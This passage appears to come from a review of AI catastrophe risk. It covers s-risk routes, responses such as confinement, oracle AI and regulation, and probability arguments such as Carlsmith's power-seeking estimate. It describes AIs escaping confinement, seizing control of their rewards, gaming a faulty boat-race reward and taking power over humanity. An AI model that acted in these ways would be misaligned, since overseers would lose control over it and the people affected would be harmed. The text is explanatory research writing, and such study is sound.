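A catalogue of ways to do harm could help someone do it. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore made their list of targets "intentionally incomplete". Pistono and Yampolskiy withheld details that would help attackers, were not obvious and could not be fixed quickly. They also asked other researchers to publish a solution before publishing the code that showed the problem.

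The comparison with computer security works best where a quick fix exists. A company can send a software fix to every customer, but nobody can do the same for people's tendency to believe a convincing lie. Brundage and colleagues thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. Publication therefore helps defenders least in the political domain, although public awareness may still help a little.

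Leaving things out also makes it harder to judge how complete a catalogue is. A reader who finds a gap in Turchin and Denkenberger's list of targets cannot tell whether they overlooked something or withheld it. Defenders also need to know the steps of an attack to block it, but those are the details that would help an attacker most. A general entry such as "criminals may use AI for fraud" is of little use to defenders or attackers.

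Brundage and colleagues suggested some compromises between openness and secrecy. Experts could assess the risks of a result before publication, as already happened in biotechnology. Researchers could share sensitive work only with organisations they trusted, or companies could let customers use an AI without giving them the underlying code. They posed these ideas as questions and stressed that openness has clear benefits. They also warned that firms might use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

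### Misuse in the assessments of 2025 and 2026

Yampolskiy's complaint that researchers neglected deliberate harm is out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), part of a series that began after governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put malicious use first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept this order and divided malicious use into four parts: criminal content such as scams and blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

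Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, while its use for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. The evidence on weapons was mainly that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop them. Based on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control.

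Bengio and colleagues also took up the problem that Pistono and Yampolskiy had left open. Developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download the numbers that determine how the model behaves. They cannot recall a model after release, and users can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily. The attackers in these assessments mostly misuse systems that other people built for ordinary purposes. This is closer to the misuse Brundage and colleagues described than to deliberately building an evil AI.

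The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists misuse and crime first among the most pressing concerns and puts catastrophic and existential risks in a separate category, whose triggers it describes as poorly understood. The two categories overlap, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes the spread of dangerous capabilities, which is dangerous largely because of what people might do with them. The report also leaves out military uses, although armed forces come first on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of those who might build a malevolent AI.

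## By which routes could AI cause suffering on an astronomical scale?

The catalogues mostly measured a catastrophe by the number of deaths or, as in Bostrom's classes of 2002, by how far humanity falls short of its potential. Neither measure singles out the risk of a future in which an enormous number of beings live and suffer, which is called a suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability.

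On severity, they reasoned from individual lives. Many people think some fates are worse than death. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most respondents thought this of incontinence, of relying on a feeding tube and of being unable to get out of bed. A civilisation could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction, which at least leaves nobody to suffer. The numbers could be huge, since one published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Sotala and Gloor distinguished three outcomes:

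- In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true of all the people who will ever live.

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016, Center on Long-Term Risk) gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so humanity has hardly lost any of its potential, but this future still counts as an s-risk.

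Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation. It explicitly excludes suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks) and pain inside computer simulations. Its grid includes simulations that replace people and feel nothing, but not simulations that suffer.

### The sources

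The earliest of the main texts is Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). It described four ways in which spreading into space could multiply suffering: carrying wild animals to other planets, simulating minds that can feel, using software that suffers as it works, and something nobody has thought of. In the 2019 version, Tomasik put the chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 percent. This figure ignores happiness, so it is not the chance that the future will be bad overall.

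He also considered the reply that crueller aliens might fill the space that humanity left empty. Suppose that colonisation by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering, and that colonisation guided by human values causes half a unit. Suppose also that there is an even chance that an AI or some other force without compassion takes control of humanity's expansion, which again causes 1 unit. The expected suffering from humanity's expansion is then

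0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

On these figures, humanity's expansion reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75 percent, and Tomasik found a chance that high hard to believe.

Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. Althaus and Gloor later argued that discussions of AI had considered only utopia and extinction. A year after that, Gloor and Sotala set out routes by which AI could cause astronomical suffering in a journal article. Much of its material on superintelligence came from an earlier paper by Gloor.

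### Suffering as a by-product

Sotala and Gloor feared that a superintelligence might build worker robots and software agents that feel pain. Pain seems to have evolved to guide behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that ruled alone would also lack the pressures that led people to evolve empathy.

Such workers might have bad feelings without good ones, because an AI that wanted obedient workers would find fear more useful than joy. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific responses, such as running away, while joy prompts play and exploration, which build up a person's skills and friendships.

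Even an AI that disliked suffering might create such workers if it was in a hurry. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in colonising space costs 10¹⁴ potential lives. Suppose that an AI wants the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering and would need an extra year to design painless robots. There are about 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the delay would cost

3 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²¹ lives.

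The AI would use the suffering robots unless their suffering outweighed the value of all those lives.

This route depends on how simple a process can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, few subroutines may suffer. Tomasik, in *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, saw only differences of degree between people and simpler processes, in which case a great many subroutines might suffer. The route also assumes that pain is efficient for designed minds. The philosopher David Pearce proposed minds that move between better and worse kinds of bliss. If these worked as well as minds that feel pain, an AI would not need to use pain.

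Simulations are a second source of unintended suffering. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroys them. Sotala and Gloor added that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations, which would repeat the suffering of wild animals. Tomasik thought that AIs at war might predict each other's moves by simulating many possible battles.

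The claim that simulations could suffer requires a narrower assumption about sentience than the claim that subroutines could. It assumes only that a sufficiently exact digital copy of a person or an animal would feel what the original feels. But for simulations to cause suffering this way, the AI must also need that much detail. Insurers predict accidents without simulating drivers, and an AI that could predict people's behavior from a similarly crude model would have no reason to create conscious simulations.

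### Threats and cruelty

An AI in a conflict could also create suffering minds, or threaten to, until an opponent who cares about suffering gives way. Concern for suffering therefore makes an agent easier to blackmail, so Sotala and Gloor warned against making the reduction of suffering an AI's backup goal in a world with rival AIs. The opponent only has to believe that the minds can suffer for the threat to work, but the result is a disaster only if they really can.

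Some people would cause suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor mentioned Roman gladiator fights, mass shooters who fantasised about torture, and the widespread wish to see criminals suffer. With advanced technology, a government could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them. Computer game players already kill thousands of simulated opponents each, and future games might use opponents that can feel.

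They also described a well-meant plan that would make cruelty almost certain, in which the creators of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or a galaxy and impose no rules on what happens there. If each of eight billion people received one star, and one person in a million used it for torture, 8,000 stars would be used this way. At 10²⁵ minds per star, there could be 8 × 10²⁸ victims.

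### Why superintelligence is both cause and cure

Competition could produce some of these outcomes without a superintelligence, because the most productive minds may not be happy. Bostrom imagined uploaded workers who toil in pain for decades and wish they had never been born. Hanson expected uploaded workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor pointed out that this would be true only if economic pressure happened to favor well-being. People may be unable to stop such competition even if they all dislike the result. For example, almost everyone would gain if every country halved its armed forces and spent the savings on something useful, but no country has a reason to go first.

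A superintelligence that became a singleton could enforce such an agreement and outlaw cruelty everywhere. Sotala and Gloor thought superintelligence was the most likely way for a singleton to arise soon, and therefore a possible way to prevent astronomical suffering. But nobody could stop a singleton with the wrong goals from filling the galaxy with suffering workers. A singleton that cared only about humans or minds much like theirs might also ignore the suffering of its own subroutines.

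### Near misses

Tomasik argued in an essay about "near misses" on his website Reducing Suffering that an AI with almost the right goals could be much worse than one with exactly the right goals. In his extreme example, an AI has a perfect description of what people value and is told to maximise it. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake then reverses the sign of its goal, as a hacker does in Yampolskiy's matrix, and the AI creates the worst world it can. An AI that knew nothing about human values could not target what people hate so precisely.

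In his milder example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds. The AI slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Sotala and Gloor worried that an AI might learn values that people once held and now reject. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain.

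By a rough comparison, an indifferent AI might cause less suffering than one with nearly human values. Suppose a paperclip-maximizing AI spends one billionth of its resources on workers and simulations that suffer. An AI with nearly human values spends half of its resources on creating minds, and one in a hundred of these minds suffers. The second AI then spends half a percent of its resources on minds that suffer, five million times the first AI's share.

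Tomasik thought that research on giving AI human values could increase the risk of a near miss before reducing it. That risk is close to zero if nobody tries and zero if people succeed completely, so it must peak somewhere in between, and he did not know which side of the peak humanity was on. He also calculated when teaching an AI to oppose suffering would do more harm than good. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could. Success can then remove only that millionth, while an error that reversed the AI's goal would produce all the suffering possible. The attempt therefore does more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million.

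He called this calculation simplistic and did not claim that near misses are worse overall. An indifferent AI might simulate people in unbearable pain whenever that was useful, while an AI with nearly human values might at least rule out torture. Engineers can also guard against a reversed sign in the AI's goal, for instance by having independent teams specify the goal and comparing the results.

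Sotala and Gloor discussed two other precautions. Designers could give the AI a simpler, less ambitious goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They could also, as Yudkowsky suggested, avoid giving the AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not point it towards anything worse than death. Such an AI could not create the best futures either, because it would lack the information to identify them.

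### Three objections

Critics can object that nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer. Althaus and Gloor argued that astronomical suffering is a disjunctive prediction, which may be fairly likely to come true even if each scenario is improbable. But most of the routes need digital minds to be able to suffer. Suppose that the chance of this is 30 percent, and that if it is true, each of five independent routes has a 10 percent chance of happening. The total is

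0.3 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 12 percent.

With fifty such routes it would be just under 30 percent, and adding more routes of this kind could not raise it further. This limit does not apply to wild animals and other biological victims. But Tomasik thought that making other planets habitable would take thousands of years, by which time digital minds would probably have made it irrelevant.

A second objection is that almost nobody wants such a future. This is a strong objection to the routes that depend on cruelty, but suffering as a by-product requires only that people or AIs want something else more. Farmers rarely want to hurt animals, yet people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion in 2012, many of them after miserable lives on factory farms. 80,000 Hours, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, argued that atrocities are so common in history that people should expect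 more of them.

Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, thought that people are "not evil, just lazy", so meat grown from cells could end factory farming if it became cheaper. This is a reason for hope wherever the kinder method is also more efficient. Carl Shulman argued that even slightly benevolent civilisations would create more pleasure than pain. That is an argument against net suffering, but it doesn't rule out astronomical suffering. If a civilisation devoted 1 percent of its resources to pleasure and 0.1 percent to pain, it could produce ten times as much pleasure as pain, and the amount of pain would still be astronomical.

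The third objection is about ethics. For a classical utilitarian, 10³⁵ happy lives easily outweigh 10²⁵ miserable ones. People will disagree if they hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or that one miserable life outweighs more than ten billion happy ones. Sotala and Gloor replied that nearly every moral view gives some reason to prevent suffering, and that the disagreement matters mainly when a measure reduces either the risk of extinction or the risk of suffering but increases the other. They recommended looking for measures that avoid this trade-off. Such measures may be hard to find, and Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compared the risks partly because reducing one can increase another. Tomasik advised people who care most about suffering to compromise with supporters of space travel.

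### Later typologies

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted the routes by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a side effect of someone pursuing another goal. Agential s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, and natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent.

| Route | Baumann's class |
|---|---|
| Workers that learn through pain | Incidental |
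| Simulations for research or prediction | Incidental |
| Violent games with characters that can feel | Incidental |
| Threats made during a conflict | Agential |
| Sadism, hatred and revenge | Agential |
| Wild animals on many planets | Natural, or incidental if people put them there |

This separates cases that Sotala and Gloor had grouped together as cruelty. A player who enjoys a violent game may not care whether its characters can feel, while a sadist wants them to. Near misses are harder to classify, because an AI whose goal was accidentally reversed causes harm on purpose. Preventing that accident calls for careful engineering rather than keeping cruel people out of power.

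Baumann worried least about natural s-risks, because nobody has found any sign of life beyond Earth. He warned that all his examples together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, and that vivid examples can seem more typical than they are. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* kept the three classes.

S-risks remained a minor topic in general surveys such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which covers them in an optional note. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), Jon Leighton and David Veldran proposed a different division of the routes: people misusing AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong values, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. The third route doesn't require a near miss, since an AI that copied today's values exactly might, for example, keep factory farms running for as long as it was in charge.

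## Which responses did the early surveys propose, and what gaps did they find?

Most of the catalogues describe dangers at length and defences only briefly. The main exception is Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses. MIRI first published it as a technical report in July 2013 because, at 60 pages with more than 250 references, it was too long for a journal. A shorter version appeared in *Physica Scripta* in 2015.

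Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals into three families: action by society, external constraints on an AI, and designs that make the AI itself safe. They concentrated on AGIs that might do harm "even if the intentions of their owners were benign", and this focus affects which routes to catastrophe the proposals can block.

### Action by society

The first option was to do nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that anyone who ignored the risk had to be confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that nobody can do useful work on it yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. Some writers held the last view. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, suggested that the fate of one planet's inhabitants means little on a cosmic scale and that more intelligent machines might as well replace them.

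Sotala and Yampolskiy answered the first belief with the experts' own disagreement. If nobody can forecast AGI reliably, nobody can be sure that it is far away. They also compared it with asteroids. On a high estimate, an asteroid that could threaten civilisation hits the Earth once in 100,000 years, so the chance of one in the next century is

100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 percent.

People consider asteroid defence worth studying, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI within a century was considerably more likely than an asteroid strike. This is a good argument for some research, but it doesn't settle how much.

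A second option was to fit AGIs into society's existing institutions. Hanson argued that people need not care what AGIs want as long as the AGIs obey the law and respect property. Younger people could band together and seize retirees' wealth, but they don't, and AGIs might treat humanity the same way. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that someone would have to enforce the law on AGIs. People could not do this for long, so the enforcers would have to be AGIs with the right values. The proposal therefore depends on solving the design problem first, and it also fails if a takeoff is too fast for institutions to adapt.

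They had more hope for regulation. Proposals ranged from review boards for risky research to a treaty under which experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a technology. If there was, states would have to regulate or pause the research. Shulman suggested using AIs as treaty inspectors. An inspector that could report only violations could look at everything without giving away state secrets.

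Regulating AGI would be difficult because no clear line separates it from narrow AI, and secret AGI research is easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Miller thought that a country losing the AGI race might start a nuclear war to stop the winner. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not know which form of regulation would work best.

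Other writers wanted to make people more capable so that AGIs would not leave them behind. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought uploading was the most promising way. For example, if an uploaded research team ran 1,000 times faster than ordinary people, it would do about 83 years of safety research in a month. The team would also have enormous power, so it would have to be extremely trustworthy. AGIs built to be easy to modify would probably overtake uploads eventually, so uploading is a way to gain time.

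The last option was to give up the technology. The environmental writer Bill McKibben offered precedents, including Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s and China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that Japan later fought in the Second World War and that China now has a navy. They knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good, and did not consider a ban viable. A related proposal, to regulate chip factories, looks more practical. Gwern Branwen noted that progress in computing depends on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily find and control.

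### Constraints and designs

One external constraint is confinement, which can be combined with tests of the AI's honesty and the option of resetting it. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought these measures would be useful against AIs of limited intelligence but useless against a superintelligence. They suggested developing cheap, ready-made confinement software, since a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might not have prepared anything. But such a team might then think it needed no other precautions.

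The other constraint is enforcement, in which AIs police one another. People would not have to guard something cleverer than they are, but enforcement works only if most of the AIs have values compatible with human ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore treated it as a variant of the third family, safe design.

| Design | How it is meant to work | Sotala and Yampolskiy's view |
|---|---|---|
| "Oracle" AI | The AI only answers questions | A useful step, but owners will want to let it act |
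| Fixed moral rules | Programmers build in Asimov's laws of robotics, Kant's ethics or utilitarianism | Too simple to capture human values |
| Value learning | The AI works out what people want, or would want if they knew more | The most reliable approach, if it can work |
| Reinforcement learning | People reward good behaviour | Safe only while people control the rewards |
| Human-like AI | The AI copies the way human minds form values | Less reliable, but perhaps easier to build |
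| AGI "nanny" | A limited AGI guards the world while people work on a better one | Promising, but its goals may be just as hard to specify |
| Formal verification | The AI proves that each change to itself leaves its goals intact | The only way to be highly confident, but perhaps impossible |
| Weak or modest motives | The AI cares little about the future, or is easy to satisfy | Helpful with limited AIs, but not enough alone |

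An AI that cares little about the future has less reason to plan a takeover. Suppose, with invented figures, that it halves the value of a reward for each day it has to wait. A takeover worth 1,000 in ten days is then worth

1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 1

today, so the AI would rather have a reward of 2 now. The weakness is that an AI can reach a distant goal through a series of short steps, each of which pays at once. It might also ruin humanity's long-term prospects because it does not care about them.

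Formal verification has a different weakness. Attackers have broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs' assumptions did not match how people used the protocols. A proof about an AI's goals would need an accurate description of human values as well as of the machine.

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended regulation, merging people with machines, confining AIs, building AIs that only answer questions (oracles), and giving AIs weak motives. For the long term, they preferred value learning, with human-like AI as the fallback and better formal verification to support both. Their main recommendation was more funding for research into safe AGI.

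### Five interventions in the fault tree

Barrett and Baum took five of these measures, mostly from the survey, and added them to their fault tree. In that tree, a superintelligence can cause a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold.

| Intervention | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Review boards | Stop projects that would build a seed AI; make the others use containment |
| Human enhancement | Helps people keep up during a soft takeoff |
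| Confinement | Makes escape less likely |
| Enforcement by AIs | Makes escape less likely |
| Encouraging safety research | Makes all 30 ways of failing to give the AI safe goals less likely |

The tree shows where a measure would not help. Enhancing people does nothing in a hard takeoff, which is too fast even for enhanced people to keep up with. Review boards may work better on large, dedicated projects, such as partial copies of the brain, than on an AI that emerges from a network nobody planned.

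The five measures act on only three of the six conditions. None affects whether a takeoff is possible, whether an AI makes its own goals safe, or whether anything deters it. Barrett and Baum meant the selection as an illustration, so people might still be able to act on the other three. Probably nobody can control whether a takeoff is possible, but it is not obvious that nobody can influence deterrence. Barrett and Baum cited Bostrom's view that nobody could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, but Shulman had already suggested ways to make cooperation more attractive to weaker AIs.

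### What had changed by 2018

In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter described a field that had grown a great deal and had started doing experiments. Sotala and Yampolskiy had considered reinforcement learning unworkable as a basis for safety, because a powerful AI could seize control of its own rewards. But Everitt and colleagues considered it the most promising framework for building AGI. Researchers were therefore trying to make reinforcement learning safe, although the earlier survey had advised against relying on it.

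In one computer game, an AI meant to win a boat race went round in circles and crashed into obstacles because its reward function was subtly wrong. One remedy was to let the AI learn the reward from people. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a person watched pairs of short video clips of the AI's behaviour and chose the better one, and the AI learned what to aim for from these choices. This is a modest form of value learning, because it teaches the AI what one person approves of in a clip, which is far from what humanity would want if it knew more.

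Other experiments tried to prevent mistakes during training. A standard learning program makes about a million fatal errors, such as jumping off a cliff, before it plays a game well. Saunders and colleagues used examples labelled by a person to train a second program to block dangerous moves. It prevented every catastrophe in simple games but only some in more complex ones. In formal verification, Katz and colleagues proved facts about the behaviour of neural networks with 300 units, though none as broad as "this system respects human values".

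Research on AGI's effects on society lagged behind technical research. Everitt and colleagues found seven clusters of problems in the research agendas of the time. Six concerned the AI itself, such as how to specify its goals or ensure that it accepts correction. The seventh was AGI's legal, economic, political and military consequences, and only the agenda of the Future of Life Institute, a charity, was broad enough to cover it. The extended version of their review has about seven pages on design ideas and three on public policy. They remarked that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist, because governments rarely separated it from policy on AI in general.

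They also reported Baum's warning that regulation could backfire if researchers looked for ways around it. He preferred to encourage norms that would make developers want to build safe AI. Such norms might work on careless developers but would have little effect on malicious ones.

### Which routes would the responses block?

None of these writers compared the responses with the full range of routes in the catalogues. In the table below, "yes" means a measure would largely block the route if it worked as intended, "partly" means it would help in some cases, and "no" means it would do little or nothing. The marks are rough judgements based on how each measure is meant to work.

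| Response | Escape | Voluntary release | Deliberate misuse | Competition | Slow handover | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal integration | no | partly | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Regulation | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Human enhancement | partly | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Ban on AGI | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Confinement | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
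| Enforcement by AIs | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | no |
| AIs with human values | yes | yes | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Weak or modest motives | yes | partly | no | no | no | partly |

Confinement does not prevent suffering because simulated minds can suffer inside a sealed computer. Enhancement is marked "no" for misuse because it also helps people who want to do harm. A ban on AGI leaves narrow AI available to criminals and to companies that want to automate their decisions. AIs that share human values would have less to fight over, but a rival who skipped giving its AI those values might still build a powerful AI first.

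The last four rows are the technical measures. Each would block escape, and one would also make voluntary release safe, but none gets a "yes" for misuse, competition, slow handover or suffering. Most technical proposals therefore assume a careful developer who wants a safe AI and has time to build one. Different judgements would change some of the marks.

Sotala and Yampolskiy saw much of this gap themselves. They wrote that it was "not enough to ensure that only some AGIs are safe", and that confinement, oracles and weak motives could help a cautious team but would not stop others from building something dangerous. They deliberately left out misuse by focusing on owners with good intentions. They also recommended no measure aimed mainly at slow handover, which is harder to excuse because slow handover was the first of their two arguments for the risk.

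Regulation and a ban cover the most routes, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation faced great difficulties and a ban was hopeless. The measures they trusted most in the long run, such as value learning, depend on what developers choose to do.

### Would solving alignment first be enough?

Supporters of technical work can reply that a safe and powerful AGI would supply the means to block the other routes. It could inspect laboratories for banned research, defend computers against criminals and find cures for engineered diseases. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly preferred research on safe AGI to plans for integration, because a good design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff. Karnofsky had suggested that the first team to build an AI that only calculates answers could use it to prevent anyone else from creating a dangerous AGI.

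This is the best argument for putting technical research first, but it is a conjunctive argument. Researchers must solve the problem, a careful team must reach powerful AI before a careless one, and the team must then be willing and able to stop everyone else. With invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, each given the ones before it, the plan works with probability

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In this example, the technical problem is the most likely of the three to go well, and solving it for certain would raise the overall probability only to 0.25. Raising either of the other two probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7 would bring it to 0.28.

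The last step would also give the team something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and the public would have to trust the team to give it up. The plan is also poorly suited to the slow handover, because an AI that guards people against every other danger makes them more dependent on AI.

### Counterparts in 2026

Some of the proposals have counterparts in 2026. Several large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company intends to add if a model acquires them. These frameworks resemble the proposed review boards, except that each company mainly reviews its own work. Outside auditors and government institutes test some models, often by agreement with the developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify regulators when the computation used in training passes a set threshold, but they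 do not need permission to train. The international reports that Bengio leads resemble the expert panel in the proposed treaty, but they have no power to trigger a ban.

Confinement and enforcement exist in weak forms. Developers test models in isolated computing environments and use some AI systems to check the output of others. Learning from people's choices between two examples has gone furthest, since companies use it to train chatbots.

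The more ambitious proposals have not been carried out. No treaty allows experts to halt AI research, no government has banned AGI, and nobody has uploaded a human mind. Formal verification does not work on the systems where it would matter most. Nobody can prove that a large language model will keep the same goals after further training, or even state those goals precisely enough to begin a proof.

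## Does a longer list of routes make catastrophe more likely?

The early surveys recommended several kinds of defence because there were several routes to catastrophe. The number of routes also led Sotala to conclude that people must deal with every one, and Turchin and Denkenberger to conclude that AI safety has no single simple solution. Yampolskiy claimed less, as did Barrett and Baum, and none of them gave probabilities.

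Readers can easily run three claims together here:

- The case for AI risk does not depend on one story.
- Defences must cover many routes.
- The total probability of catastrophe is high.

A list of routes strongly supports the claim that refuting one story does not rule out catastrophe. A critic who shows that a confined AI could never escape has not shown that nobody would release one. But the entries must be real alternatives, not several ways of reaching a step that the critic already doubts. The claim that several defences are needed also requires that no single measure would block most of the routes. The claim that more routes make catastrophe more likely requires probabilities for the routes and some account of how they are related, and none of these four works supplied both.

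### Five routes at 10 percent

Suppose that a catalogue lists five routes, and that each has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

If the routes each have a 10 percent chance of occurring but always occur together, the total chance of catastrophe is only 10 percent, because they all lead to it in the same futures.

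The routes may also share a precondition, such as someone building an AGI at all. Let the precondition have a probability of 0.3, and let each route then have an independent one-in-three chance. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, since 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1, but the total is

0.3 × (1 − (⅔)⁵) ≈ 26 percent.

Finally, the routes may exclude one another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that some of the catastrophes it describes are incompatible. This makes the total chance of catastrophe higher. If no two of the five routes can happen in the same future, their chances add up to 50 percent.

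| How the routes are related | Five routes | Five routes, one blocked | Ten routes | Twenty routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share a precondition | 26% | 24% | 29% | 30% |
| Independent | 41% | 34% | 65% | 88% |
| Exclude one another | 50% | 40% | 100% | Impossible |

The last cell is impossible because the chances would add up to 200 percent, so some of the estimates would have to be wrong.

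When the routes always occur together, catastrophe is completely overdetermined, so blocking one route changes nothing, and the total probability is at its lowest. The total is highest when the routes exclude one another, and blocking one then removes its full 10 points. So for routes of a given probability, an argument that blocking one achieves nothing is also a reason to think that a longer list adds little to the total.

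A shared precondition also weakens Sotala's conclusion that people must deal with every route. Halving the chance of the precondition cuts the total from 26 to 13 percent, while blocking three of the five routes cuts it only to 17 percent. A reader of Sotala's 2016 posts agreed that almost no single measure could stop every scenario, but named two exceptions, destroying all computers and quickly creating a benevolent superintelligence that rules alone. Neither plan is attractive, but both act on something all the routes share. All 324 combinations in Sotala's later chapter share the assumption that the AI's values conflict with people's.

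### Splitting and lumping

The critics of 2011 thought the standard story was a chain of doubtful steps that its defenders had hidden. Yudkowsky later gave the opposite warning, that dividing an outcome into many stages can make it seem too unlikely, and called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and badly underestimated his chances. Jeff Kaufman quoted the warning at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) to dispute it.

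Yudkowsky described three mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of an event stage by stage. They judge each stage as it looks today instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Sotala's lists of ways an AI could gain power and autonomy correct the second mistake but not the other two.

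Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that freezing his body after death would lead to his revival. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He accepted that it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, but he still thought the method was better than guessing the overall probability directly. He noted that businesses use it successfully to predict how many people will become customers.

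Kaufman also gave an example of how dividing an event into cases can inflate its estimated probability. Someone might put the chance of a war at 50 percent, then give 50 percent each to a war with Russia and a war with China. Unless every war would be against both countries, the last two estimates imply that war is more than 50 percent likely, though the person has learned nothing that would justify a higher figure.

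Small overestimates of each route's probability can add up to a large overestimate of the total. The EA Forum writer TFD called this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive routes, each with a 1 percent chance. A reader who gives each one 3 percent is only two percentage points too high on each, but arrives at a total of 60 percent when the true figure is 20. TFD noted that people rarely do this sum and usually just call the case "disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit and harder to correct.

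### Carlsmith's six premises

The fullest conjunctive estimate came from Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he circulated in April 2021, he considered AI systems that can do three things. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand what they would gain from having power over people. He then asked how likely it was that all of the following would be true by 2070:

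1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look worth deploying.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

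His answer was about 5 percent, and a version with only three premises gave the same figure. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people or in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. His 5 percent covers only some of the routes in the catalogues, so we can't conclude from it that the total is low.

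The number of premises in the argument is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers nearly the same argument with a different set of claims. One of its claims, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, is not among Carlsmith's six premises.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought that Carlsmith's 5 percent was much too low. In his reply, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gave the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six premises he quickly chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He took the gap between the two results as a sign that he too had failed to allow fully for the multiple-stage fallacy.

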